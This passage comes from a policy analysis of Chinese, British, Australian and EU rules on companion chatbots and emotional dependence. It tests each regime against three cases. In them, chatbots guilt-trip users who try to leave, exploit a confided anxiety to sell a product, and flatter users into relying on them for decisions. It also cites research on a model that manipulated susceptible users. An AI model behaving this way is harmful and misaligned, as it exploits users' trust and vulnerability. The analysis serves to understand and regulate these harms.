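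It is unclear how much a user must confide in a chatbot for the conversation to count as emotional, and the measures contain no test for this. Singer and Sheehan describe a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Under his proposal, a conversation is emotional if at least two of three conditions hold: the software recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and the replies have a "structured empathetic style". This would cover an assistant that behaves like a companion, however the company markets it. The committee has asked for submissions for a standard to accompany the measures.

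Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the definitions. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which could help when a companion app runs on another company's model. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

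### Flattery, manipulation and the right to leave

Article 8 bans catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. Translations differ on whether a company must do all of these things to break the ban. In City-Yuwa's version, the article bans excessive catering that causes dependence and damages the user's relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. The second reading would protect users better, because someone who is already isolated may have few relationships left to damage.

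The same article bans using psychological manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Unlike the EU's ban, it does not require the harm to be significant or the technique to be "purposefully" manipulative. But someone must judge whether the decision was unreasonable. The EU's test is whether the person would have decided differently, which leaves officials less room to substitute their own idea of a good choice.

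Article 10 prohibits companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This rule will be hard to enforce without internal documents, because a company that trains its chatbot to keep conversations going could say its goal was to make them enjoyable.

The rule on leaving is much easier to apply. When a user asks to exit by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. An inspector can test this in a few minutes, without proving that the user was dependent or that the company meant to stop them leaving.

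Companies must also tell users that they are dealing with AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been online. If a company finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent, it must display a prominent notice that the replies come from AI, though many dependent users already know this.

### Crises, conversation records and vulnerable users

A company must require users to register and provide necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If it notices extreme emotional swings in a user, its chatbot must respond calmly and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

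Users can copy and delete their conversations. Companies need explicit consent to share conversation data with third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in that data. Other laws can override both consent rules.

Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, relative or other intimate relationship. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. In this mode, guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and limit spending.

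The protection for older people is vaguer. Companies must guide them towards healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and answer their requests for help. Dong and Wang think the measures define vulnerable groups too narrowly and should also consider people's mental condition. A 40-year-old with severe depression, for instance, gets no special protection until there is a crisis.

### What changed after the draft

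The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), a notice inviting public comments. In the final version, the agencies weakened several duties and made others stricter.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Services that imitate people and interact emotionally | Only those with continuing emotional interaction |
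| Flattery | Not mentioned | Ban on excessive catering to users |
| Inducing unreasonable decisions | Banned | Banned if it harms the user's rights and interests |
| User in a suicidal crisis | A human takes over and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and contacts them, but no human has to take over |
| Who must name a contact | Minors and older people | All users |
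| More than two hours of use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Virtual partners for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific rule |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

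The change to the rule on training data mattered most to companies, because nearly all of them use conversations to improve their models. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the agencies would soften or remove the rule. Users lose some control under the change, since much of what people tell a companion chatbot may not legally count as sensitive.

Dropping the requirement for a human to take over the conversation in a crisis was probably sensible. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user believed was private could make the crisis worse. The final text also no longer tells companies to assess every user's emotions and level of dependence. They will still have to make similar assessments, because they must identify users at risk and warn those who seem dependent.

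The effect on older people is less clear. A company can now offer a widow an imitation of her late husband, which might comfort her or make her easier to exploit. The measures encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people. According to Just Security, China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half have no children living at home.

### Political controls in the same measures

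The article that bans manipulation also bans chatbots from generating content that endangers national security or honour, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, spreads rumours or conflicts with "socialist core values". It also bans "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. Training data must also conform to socialist core values.

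The final text lists more kinds of forbidden political content than the draft. This may change little in practice, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required chatbots to uphold the values behind that list. The measures protect users' autonomy in personal matters from hidden steering by companies, but they also restrict users' political autonomy by requiring companies to steer them away from certain beliefs.

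The two aims also rely on some of the same measures. Companies must employ content moderators, keep logs and monitor conversations for risks. A system that scans private messages for signs of despair could also scan them for dissent, and users cannot check what it scans for.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, an article about the draft, presents the combination as a coherent philosophy. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide how intimate to become with it, intervening only in extremes such as suicide, while China recognises that users are vulnerable and has designers build social values into the product. The contrast is less sharp now that California and New York restrict flattery of children, but it still describes the treatment of adults fairly well. Xin's account leaves open who decides which values to build in.

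### Enforcement and the first months

A company must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service or adds related features, makes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check a service's assessments and filings. Just Security points out that dependence is not a separate category in these assessments. The draft would have required companies to assess how they complied with nearly all their duties, including those on dependence, but the final text does not require this.

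For breaches that no other law punishes, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Fines rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan for breaches that endanger people's lives or health and cause harm. A shutdown would affect a large company much more than these fines. The measures require a complaints procedure but do not give users a right to sue.

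The largest companies acted without first being penalized. Tencent's Yuanbao removed user-made characters on 30 June, according to Just Security, and Doubao and Qwen did the same around 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Their general-purpose assistants kept running.

Users had ten days' notice. Some lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives or had come to regard as lovers over two years of daily conversation. Some parents were relieved. The measures require advance notice when a service closes, but set no minimum period and do not require companies to help users cope with the loss.

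ByteDance, which owns Doubao, redirected users to its companion app Maoxiang. Only four characters remain in the app's minor mode, all tutors or homework helpers. But the app's July privacy policy says only that the company "may" require age verification, and children can register with an adult's phone number or identity number. Smaller apps also kept running, so some people may have moved their attachment to a product with weaker safeguards.

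### The three test cases under the Chinese measures

In Case 1, a companion chatbot tells an adult every night that it will be hurt if they leave. China's rules protect this user better than any of the Western laws discussed so far. The service must stop when the user asks to exit, so a guilt trip at that moment is a breach whether or not the user is harmed. The company could argue that typing "goodnight" is not a request to exit. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the regulator could settle the question by publishing a list of phrases that count as requests to exit.

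Case 2, in which an assistant uses someone's anxiety to sell them a costly health product, is less certain. An assistant that detects anxiety and adjusts its pitch would meet Hong's test for an emotional conversation, but one confession may not amount to continuing interaction. If the measures do apply, the user's financial loss could count as harm to their interests, and the authority would not have to show that the loss was significant. The authority would still have to find the purchase unreasonable, which is difficult if the product works. The rule on sharing data would not protect the user, because the assistant can exploit the confession without passing it to the merchant.

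The flattering assistant in Case 3 seems to match the ban on excessive catering. However, the ban covers emotional dependence and addiction, while this user depends on the assistant for decisions about work, money and family. The authority might also have to prove damage to relationships, perhaps by showing that the user no longer consults their family. The companies chose not to change their assistants, which suggests that they do not expect the measures to apply to these assistants. This kind of reliance also worries people in China. Just Security cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors there in which over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves.

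If the user is 15, the companion in Case 1 cannot legally play a romantic partner. It may be allowed to play a friend in minor mode, and the company does not need a parent's consent because the user is over 14. In Case 2, a parent could limit the teenager's spending. These protections would help in Case 3 only if the assistant counted as a human-like service.

### Whether adults are better protected, and what it costs them

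As written, China's measures protect adults from emotional dependence better than Western rules do, because they do not require significant harm and go beyond disclosures and crisis referrals. The advantage is smaller in practice because the duties are vague and enforcement depends on officials' discretion. No published case yet shows how officials would apply the duties to an ordinary guilt trip by a chatbot.

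The measures greatly reduce users' privacy. Adults must identify themselves, and the company must monitor their conversations closely enough to notice a crisis. It may then contact a relative from whom the user was hiding their problems. This could be dangerous for some people, such as those whose family causes their distress, and others may stop confiding in the chatbot when they most need help. The measures require companies to protect privacy while doing all this, but don't explain how.

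Adults have also lost products they valued, and the state restricts what the remaining products can discuss. Just Security argues that the United States should regulate emotional dependence at all ages without copying China's system. That seems feasible for at least the rule that companies must let people leave when they ask, because a company can follow it without knowing users' names, reading their messages for signs of distress or controlling their political opinions.

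### The UK plan to restrict "intimate functionalities"

British rules on chatbots are still mostly plans, and they focus on children. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, reports that both children and adults use chatbots for companionship.

In June 2026, the UK technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. Other chatbots would have to restrict "intimate functionalities", according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). Kendall said the UK would be the first country with such a ban, although China had issued its ban on virtual partners for minors two months earlier.

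In June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the government's detailed plan in a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Users of general-purpose chatbots would have to prove that they are adults only for features that enable sexually explicit interaction. The word "intimate" could cover far more than that, because teenagers also confide in ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, as Tech Policy Press points out. The department acknowledged evidence that emotionally manipulative design puts children at risk, but left that problem for later.

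In its July response to the same consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added compulsory breaks for all under-18s. Experts will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be. Of those who answered the full questionnaire, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. A break would interrupt the 15-year-old in Case 1, but the plan would not stop the chatbot from pleading with them beforehand.

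The plans respond partly to a gap in the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content with each other, but not one that only generates its own replies in private. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that Ofcom could therefore investigate X over sexualised images made by Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

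On 8 December 2026, the government opened a consultation on closing this gap, which runs until 26 January 2027. It concerns only illegal content, so a legal but manipulative reply would remain outside these duties. Another new power, section 214A of the Act, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services or features and impose time limits, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Ministers could use it against manipulative features as well as sexual ones. The first regulations, also published on 8 December, instead bar under-16s from social media from May 2027 (Smalley, 2026, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). The government has promised further regulations by July 2027.

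### Australia's codes

Australia has moved faster than the UK but also focuses on content. Industry bodies there draft online safety codes, which bind companies once the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, registers them. In September 2025 the Commissioner registered codes that cover AI companions, effective 9 March 2026. Companies whose chatbots can produce sexually explicit material, or material promoting self-harm or disordered eating, must keep that material from children, if necessary by checking users' ages. Companies that break the codes risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

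In October 2025 the Commissioner also ordered four companion companies, including the makers of Character.AI and Chai, to explain how they protect children. Their answers could reveal how the products try to keep users talking. But the codes regulate only what a chatbot shows a child, not how it builds a relationship. A companion that never mentions sex or self-harm could make a 15-year-old feel guilty every night without breaking the codes. The codes don't protect adults from emotional pressure either.

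## The EU proposals on children's safety and digital fairness, autumn 2026

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate how a chatbot builds a relationship with a child, something the Australian codes don't do. On 11 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair selling and would protect adults too. Parliament and the Council haven't adopted either proposal, and both could still change considerably.

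### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video-sharing services. It sets no such age limit for chatbots, which have their own rules in Article 14.

Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) finds that the definitions are broad enough to include general-purpose assistants and that it is hard to predict where the boundary between the two categories will fall. The boundary should rarely matter, because both categories have the same duties. The company behind an assistant like ChatGPT would gain nothing by arguing that its product is not a companion, whereas in some American states that argument might exempt it from the law.

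If minors can access a chatbot, its provider would have to:

- avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- refrain, by default, from using a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations, unless safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards
- give parents tools to enable and control access for children under 13

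These duties apply unless the provider has confirmed through an age check that the user is over 18, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* An adult who has not proved their age would therefore get the protections meant for children, as under New York's second chatbot law.

Extra rules would apply to chatbots inside social networks, video services and games. These chatbots must not start automatically or appear prominently, the service must not encourage minors to use them, and opting out must be easy. The rules would affect products such as Snapchat's My AI.

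Article 9 of the proposal bans designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including schemes that take away a benefit from users who don't return regularly. But it applies only to social media and video-sharing platforms. If a companion app took away a benefit from a teenager who skipped a day, an authority would have to argue under Article 14 that this created emotional dependence.

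### The limit on memory

An AI companion that remembers earlier conversations seems more like someone who knows the user. According to Roeingh's summary, the preamble to the proposal supports limiting memory because memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. The limit might also reduce flattery, since a short profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

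Forgetting can be dangerous, though. If a child wrote about suicide last night, a chatbot that starts afresh this morning has no record of it. The safety exception addresses this problem, which New York's law leaves open. But a provider can use the exception only if it keeps the old conversations, so sensitive information still accumulates. Someone also has to decide what counts as safety. A message about suicide clearly does, and one about loneliness might, but a companion chatbot could also mention the child's loneliness to deepen their attachment.

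A provider could try to get around the limit by treating months of messages as one endless chat and arguing that none of them belongs to an earlier interaction. New York prevents this with a 12-hour cut-off, which the EU could copy. The words "by default" are another weak point, because they imply that somebody can switch memory back on. In California only a parent can do that. If a 15-year-old in the EU could do it with one tap, and the companion kept sending messages about how much it would like to remember them, they would probably soon switch it on.

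### When does attachment become dependence?

The KIDS Act does not ban emotional engagement, which may be what makes a companion useful to a lonely teenager. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed the child, promises always to be there and encourages the child to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child might come to rely more on the companion and less on other people.

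Roeingh thinks the grey area begins where regular use turns into reliance, for instance when the chatbot acts upset if the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from others. These signs are useful, but they include both the chatbot's behaviour and its effects on the child. A provider can find upset goodbyes in its records and change that behaviour. It mostly can't see a child withdrawing from friends, which can also have many other causes.

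Time spent is a poor measure of dependence. In a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, described in Galissaire (2026), *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, 59% of those who used AI companions and 45% of those who used general-purpose AI felt that they spent more time on them than they would like. Among all the teenagers who used generative AI, 92% felt this way about at least one of the tools in the study. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction. If this feeling were the legal test, nearly every teenage user would count as dependent on something, and the test would not identify those who need help. A better test would be whether the child finds the use hard to reduce and whether it displaces sleep, school or other people.

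The rule's reach also depends on how courts read the word "likely". If a design must be likely to make a typical child dependent, few chatbots would break the rule, because dependence seems to develop in only a minority of users. If it is enough that some children will foreseeably become dependent, the rule could cover nearly every companion chatbot on the market. The second reading fits the proposal's purpose better, but it needs a limit, such as requiring that the design make dependence substantially more common than a reasonable alternative would.

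The Addictive Design Act, an American bill that Representative Becca Balint introduced in July 2026, instead lists the features that count as addictive, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). They include typing bubbles, avatars, personal information stored from earlier conversations, and conversations of more than two hours. An inspector can check such a list quickly. But a typing bubble on a homework helper poses little danger, and a chatbot with no avatar can still tell a lonely teenager that "no one else will understand", an example from Tech Policy Press.

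The EU could combine the two approaches by keeping its general test and adding a short list of behaviours presumed unlawful. Making users feel guilty for ending a conversation and claiming to be irreplaceable would be obvious candidates, since a provider can check its model for both.

Roeingh also points out that a chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one. Consistently warm and agreeable replies can have that effect, and models often learn to give them in training. Article 14 does not expressly mention training, though the duty to avoid certain "system behaviors" presumably covers learned behaviour too. The omission is more serious for a companion app that runs on another company's model, because the app's provider may be unable to retrain it. That provider would have to rely on instructions and filters, or choose a different model.

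### How could a provider test for dependence before release?

The provider has to assess the risk before any child has used the product. Measuring it in a trial would be difficult. Suppose 1% of teenagers would become dependent on a chatbot within six months anyway, and a new design would raise this to 2%. With the usual statistical thresholds, a trial would need about 2,300 teenagers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also expose thousands of children to a design that the company suspects is harmful to them, which no ethics committee should allow.

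Before release, a provider can test how the chatbot behaves. It can simulate long conversations with isolated teenagers, as the CoMPASS benchmark does with an isolated user, and count how often the chatbot encourages them to withdraw from others. It can also repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. It should vary the simulated users, because the model trained by Williams and colleagues manipulated only the few who seemed susceptible. These tests measure behaviour that plausibly leads to dependence, not dependence itself, and the link between the two is still poorly established.

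A provider can observe dependence itself only after release. It could compare two versions of its chatbot on real users and count late-night sessions, or the messages users send after saying goodbye. Software can count these without staff reading the conversations. If many more users of one version tried to stop and failed, the provider would have evidence that the version's design was the cause.

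The proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from the duty to monitor their chatbots after release. EU law usually counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A company can run a companion app with few staff. The exemption saves small companies money, but it removes the duty to monitor at the stage when harm would show up. A lighter duty, such as reporting a few simple statistics each year, would make more sense.

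The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to put companions and general chatbots in one framework, but asks for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice. Independent verification is particularly important for the pre-release assessment, because a provider that chooses its own simulated teenagers can pick ones its chatbot handles easily.

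### Who would enforce the KIDS Act

National authorities and the AI Office, which supervise compliance with the AI Act, would also enforce the rules on chatbots. According to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, companies would have to submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor review new products, and the Commission would finish investigations within 90 days.

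LaCasse describes this regime mainly as one for very large online platforms. Most companion apps are far too small to qualify, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it isn't clear how many chatbots would be audited. Ninety days is also very little time to investigate a harm that takes months to develop, unless the company already has good monitoring data.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change in consumer law

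The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that keeps its substance but applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) attributes the switch mainly to enforcement. The Commission wants to investigate some cross-border cases itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

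Some of the redrafted definitions matter a great deal for chatbots. Under one of them, continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Until now, that interpretation has appeared only in the Commission's non-binding guidance.

The test for vulnerable consumers would change too. Alongside disability, age and credulity, it would include any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Bereavement or divorce could qualify, but a few weeks of loneliness might not.

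The new part of the act is a chapter on digital fairness, with nearly twenty obligations. Breaking any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice. In cross-border cases, fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover if the Commission handles the case. If national authorities handle it, the maximum would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

### Manipulative interfaces, addictive features and AI agents

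Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from the Digital Services Act, but that law's ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including chatbot companies.

Article 10 is narrower than the Digital Services Act in one respect, because it refers to economic behaviour, whereas the Act protects "free and informed decisions" of any kind. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters regard manipulation as one way of distorting economic behaviour, so a court might refuse to apply Article 10 to a chatbot that manipulates someone into leaving their job.

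An annex lists interface designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. A leaked draft contained ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The banned practices would include false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

The Commission could extend this list by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. For example, it could add emotional appeals that a chatbot makes when a user says goodbye, without waiting years for a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over the limits of this power, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and would extend it to the whole list of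 banned practices, including offline ones.

According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the act would let consumers turn off addictive features. This is simple for a video app, where a user can turn off autoplay. It is harder for a companion chatbot, because the addictive part may be the way it talks to the user, and no existing setting turns that off. A useful setting would stop the chatbot from messaging the user first and make it answer a goodbye with only a goodbye.

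*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that the proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf. An agent might compare prices, book a hotel or cancel a subscription. A shop could mislead the agent with a false countdown that the customer never sees, and a court would have to decide whether the shop had deceived a consumer or only a program. The agent's provider could also take money to favour certain shops, as in Case 2 but without a conversation. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when agents act for them.

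### Is a conversation an "online interface"?

How much Article 10 could protect chatbot users depends largely on whether the ban covers the replies as well as the screen around them. A company would argue that the interface is the window, the menu and the buttons, and that replies are content. The tricks lawmakers had in mind when they wrote about dark patterns support this reading.

The counterargument is that a chatbot's conversation is part of its interface, because people ask for things, refuse things and leave by typing instead of pressing buttons. Article 10 covers how a trader designs, organises and operates an interface, and a company does all three when it trains a model and writes its standing instructions. It would be odd if a company could not legally hide the cancel button but could have its chatbot talk people out of cancelling.

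One way to settle the question would be to treat a reply as part of the interface if it stands between the user and something they are trying to do, such as leaving, paying or cancelling. That test would cover a reply that makes a user feel guilty for leaving, but not an over-generous opinion of someone's business plan.

Legislators could avoid the dispute with broader wording. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) recommended extending the definition of commercial practices to all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online, which would clearly include conversations. Even as drafted, Article 29 of the proposal bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter, so a company that moved a banned trick from its buttons into its chatbot's replies would risk violating it. The act also re-enacts the older rules on misleading and aggressive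 practices, which don't require an interface.

### How the proposals differ from the AI Act's ban

| | AI Act, ban on manipulation | KIDS Act, Article 14 | Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Objective or effect is enough, but a manipulative technique must be "purposefully" so | Not required | Not required |
| Effect on the user | A materially distorted decision | Emotional dependence is likely | Deception, manipulation or distorted economic behaviour is likely |
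| Harm | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Who is protected | Everyone | Minors, and users not shown to be adults | Consumers of any age |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 6% of turnover | 6% of turnover |
| Status | Applies since February 2025 | Proposal | Proposal |

The biggest change is that the proposals drop the harm threshold. The AI Act requires an authority to connect a technique to a decision and that decision to serious harm, while either proposal would let it act on the design and its likely effect. However, each proposal is narrower in scope than the AI Act. Article 14 does not protect adults who have proved their age, and Article 10 probably does little about decisions unrelated to buying or using a service.

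### The three test cases under the proposals

In Case 1, a companion chatbot tells an adult every night that it will be hurt if they leave. The Digital Fairness Act would improve this user's position considerably, because staying online would count as a transactional decision and nobody would have to prove that the user had lost sleep. An authority would still have to show that the pleading is likely to manipulate people. A company would point out that pleading delayed people by less than half a minute in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The authority could answer that most of the people who kept talking had repeated that they wanted to go.

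If the user in Case 1 is 15, Article 14 applies. One of Roeingh's examples is a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves. The authority would have to show that the design makes emotional dependence likely, which is easier than showing that this teenager is dependent.

Case 2, in which an assistant uses what someone confided about their anxiety to sell them a costly health product, comes under another part of the Digital Fairness Act, Article 12. It would ban all traders from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses health data or other specially protected information. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics. Inferring that somebody is anxious and choosing a product to match looks very much like profiling, though the company might argue that responding to one remark doesn't count.

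The result would be different if the user had confided about a divorce, which is not specially protected information. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The user would have to rely on the general rules about vulnerable consumers and aggressive practices.

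Article 12 bans showing a 15-year-old any advertising based on profiling if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. The act doesn't oblige companies to find out, but they would often know from the KIDS Act's age checks. The limit on memory would also stop the assistant from using a confession from an earlier conversation.

In Case 3, an assistant flatters a user who gradually lets it make decisions about work, money and family. The Digital Fairness Act would let an authority argue that the flattery distorts the user's decision to keep using the assistant. This argument is better than any available under the current directive, but it would still be difficult to make because the user is satisfied and the assistant's replies may not count as part of an interface. The decisions about work and family would remain outside consumer law.

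Article 14 would help a 15-year-old in Case 3 only if their dependence is emotional. It might cover a teenager who is fond of an assistant that praises them, but it would not cover one who lets software decide because it is easier, even though that teenager may be losing just as much independence. Replacing "emotional dependencies" with wording that includes reliance on a chatbot's judgement would close this gap.

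### Objections, and the Commission's reasons

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the KIDS Act was "reversing the burden of proof", because companies would have to show that their services are safe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which would lower the risk of emotional dependence, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time. Counting time is sensible, since it is the main thing people lose when they can't stop using a companion chatbot.

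Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the Digital Fairness Act still leaves too much responsibility with users instead of companies. This criticism applies to an off switch, because the people who most need it may be the least likely to use it.

Galissaire makes a similar point about parental controls in the KIDS Act. In the YouGov survey, 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their child did. Parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot won't adjust its settings. Among the children of that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to guide their children.

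Galissaire also asks why children under 13 could talk to an AI companion with a parent's permission when they generally couldn't have a social media account. There may be good reasons, but she wants evidence for them. An expert report for the Commission had recommended in July that under-13s not have unsupervised access to social media or AI companions, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). The proposal roughly follows that advice for companions.

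CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, objects that the KIDS Act overlaps with other laws and that collecting age and identity data on this scale would attract criminals. One feature could indeed come under the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law at once, but for emotional dependence on chatbots, too little law has been the bigger problem so far. The worry about data is more serious. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, shares it, and told The New York Times that age verification is not a "silver bullet".

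Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) discusses whether the act could slow innovation. American companies would have to follow the same rules for European children, so European companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage in their home market. But, as in the American states, compliance costs would burden small companies most, and some providers would probably exclude minors. The Digital Fairness Act's rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which is sooner than most companies would like.

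### Where the proposals stand

The feedback period for the KIDS Act closed on 26 November 2026. The Commission will summarise the responses for Parliament and the Council, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Parliament may want stricter rules on access. It passed a non-binding resolution in November 2025 calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent, as the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* explains.

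Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it in November. Parliament had asked for legislation on addictive design in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's paper *Digital Fairness Act*, so it is unlikely to reject the idea. If the act takes three years to negotiate, as the AI Act did, its ban on manipulative interfaces won't apply until about the end of 2030, and the 2005 directive will remain in force until then.
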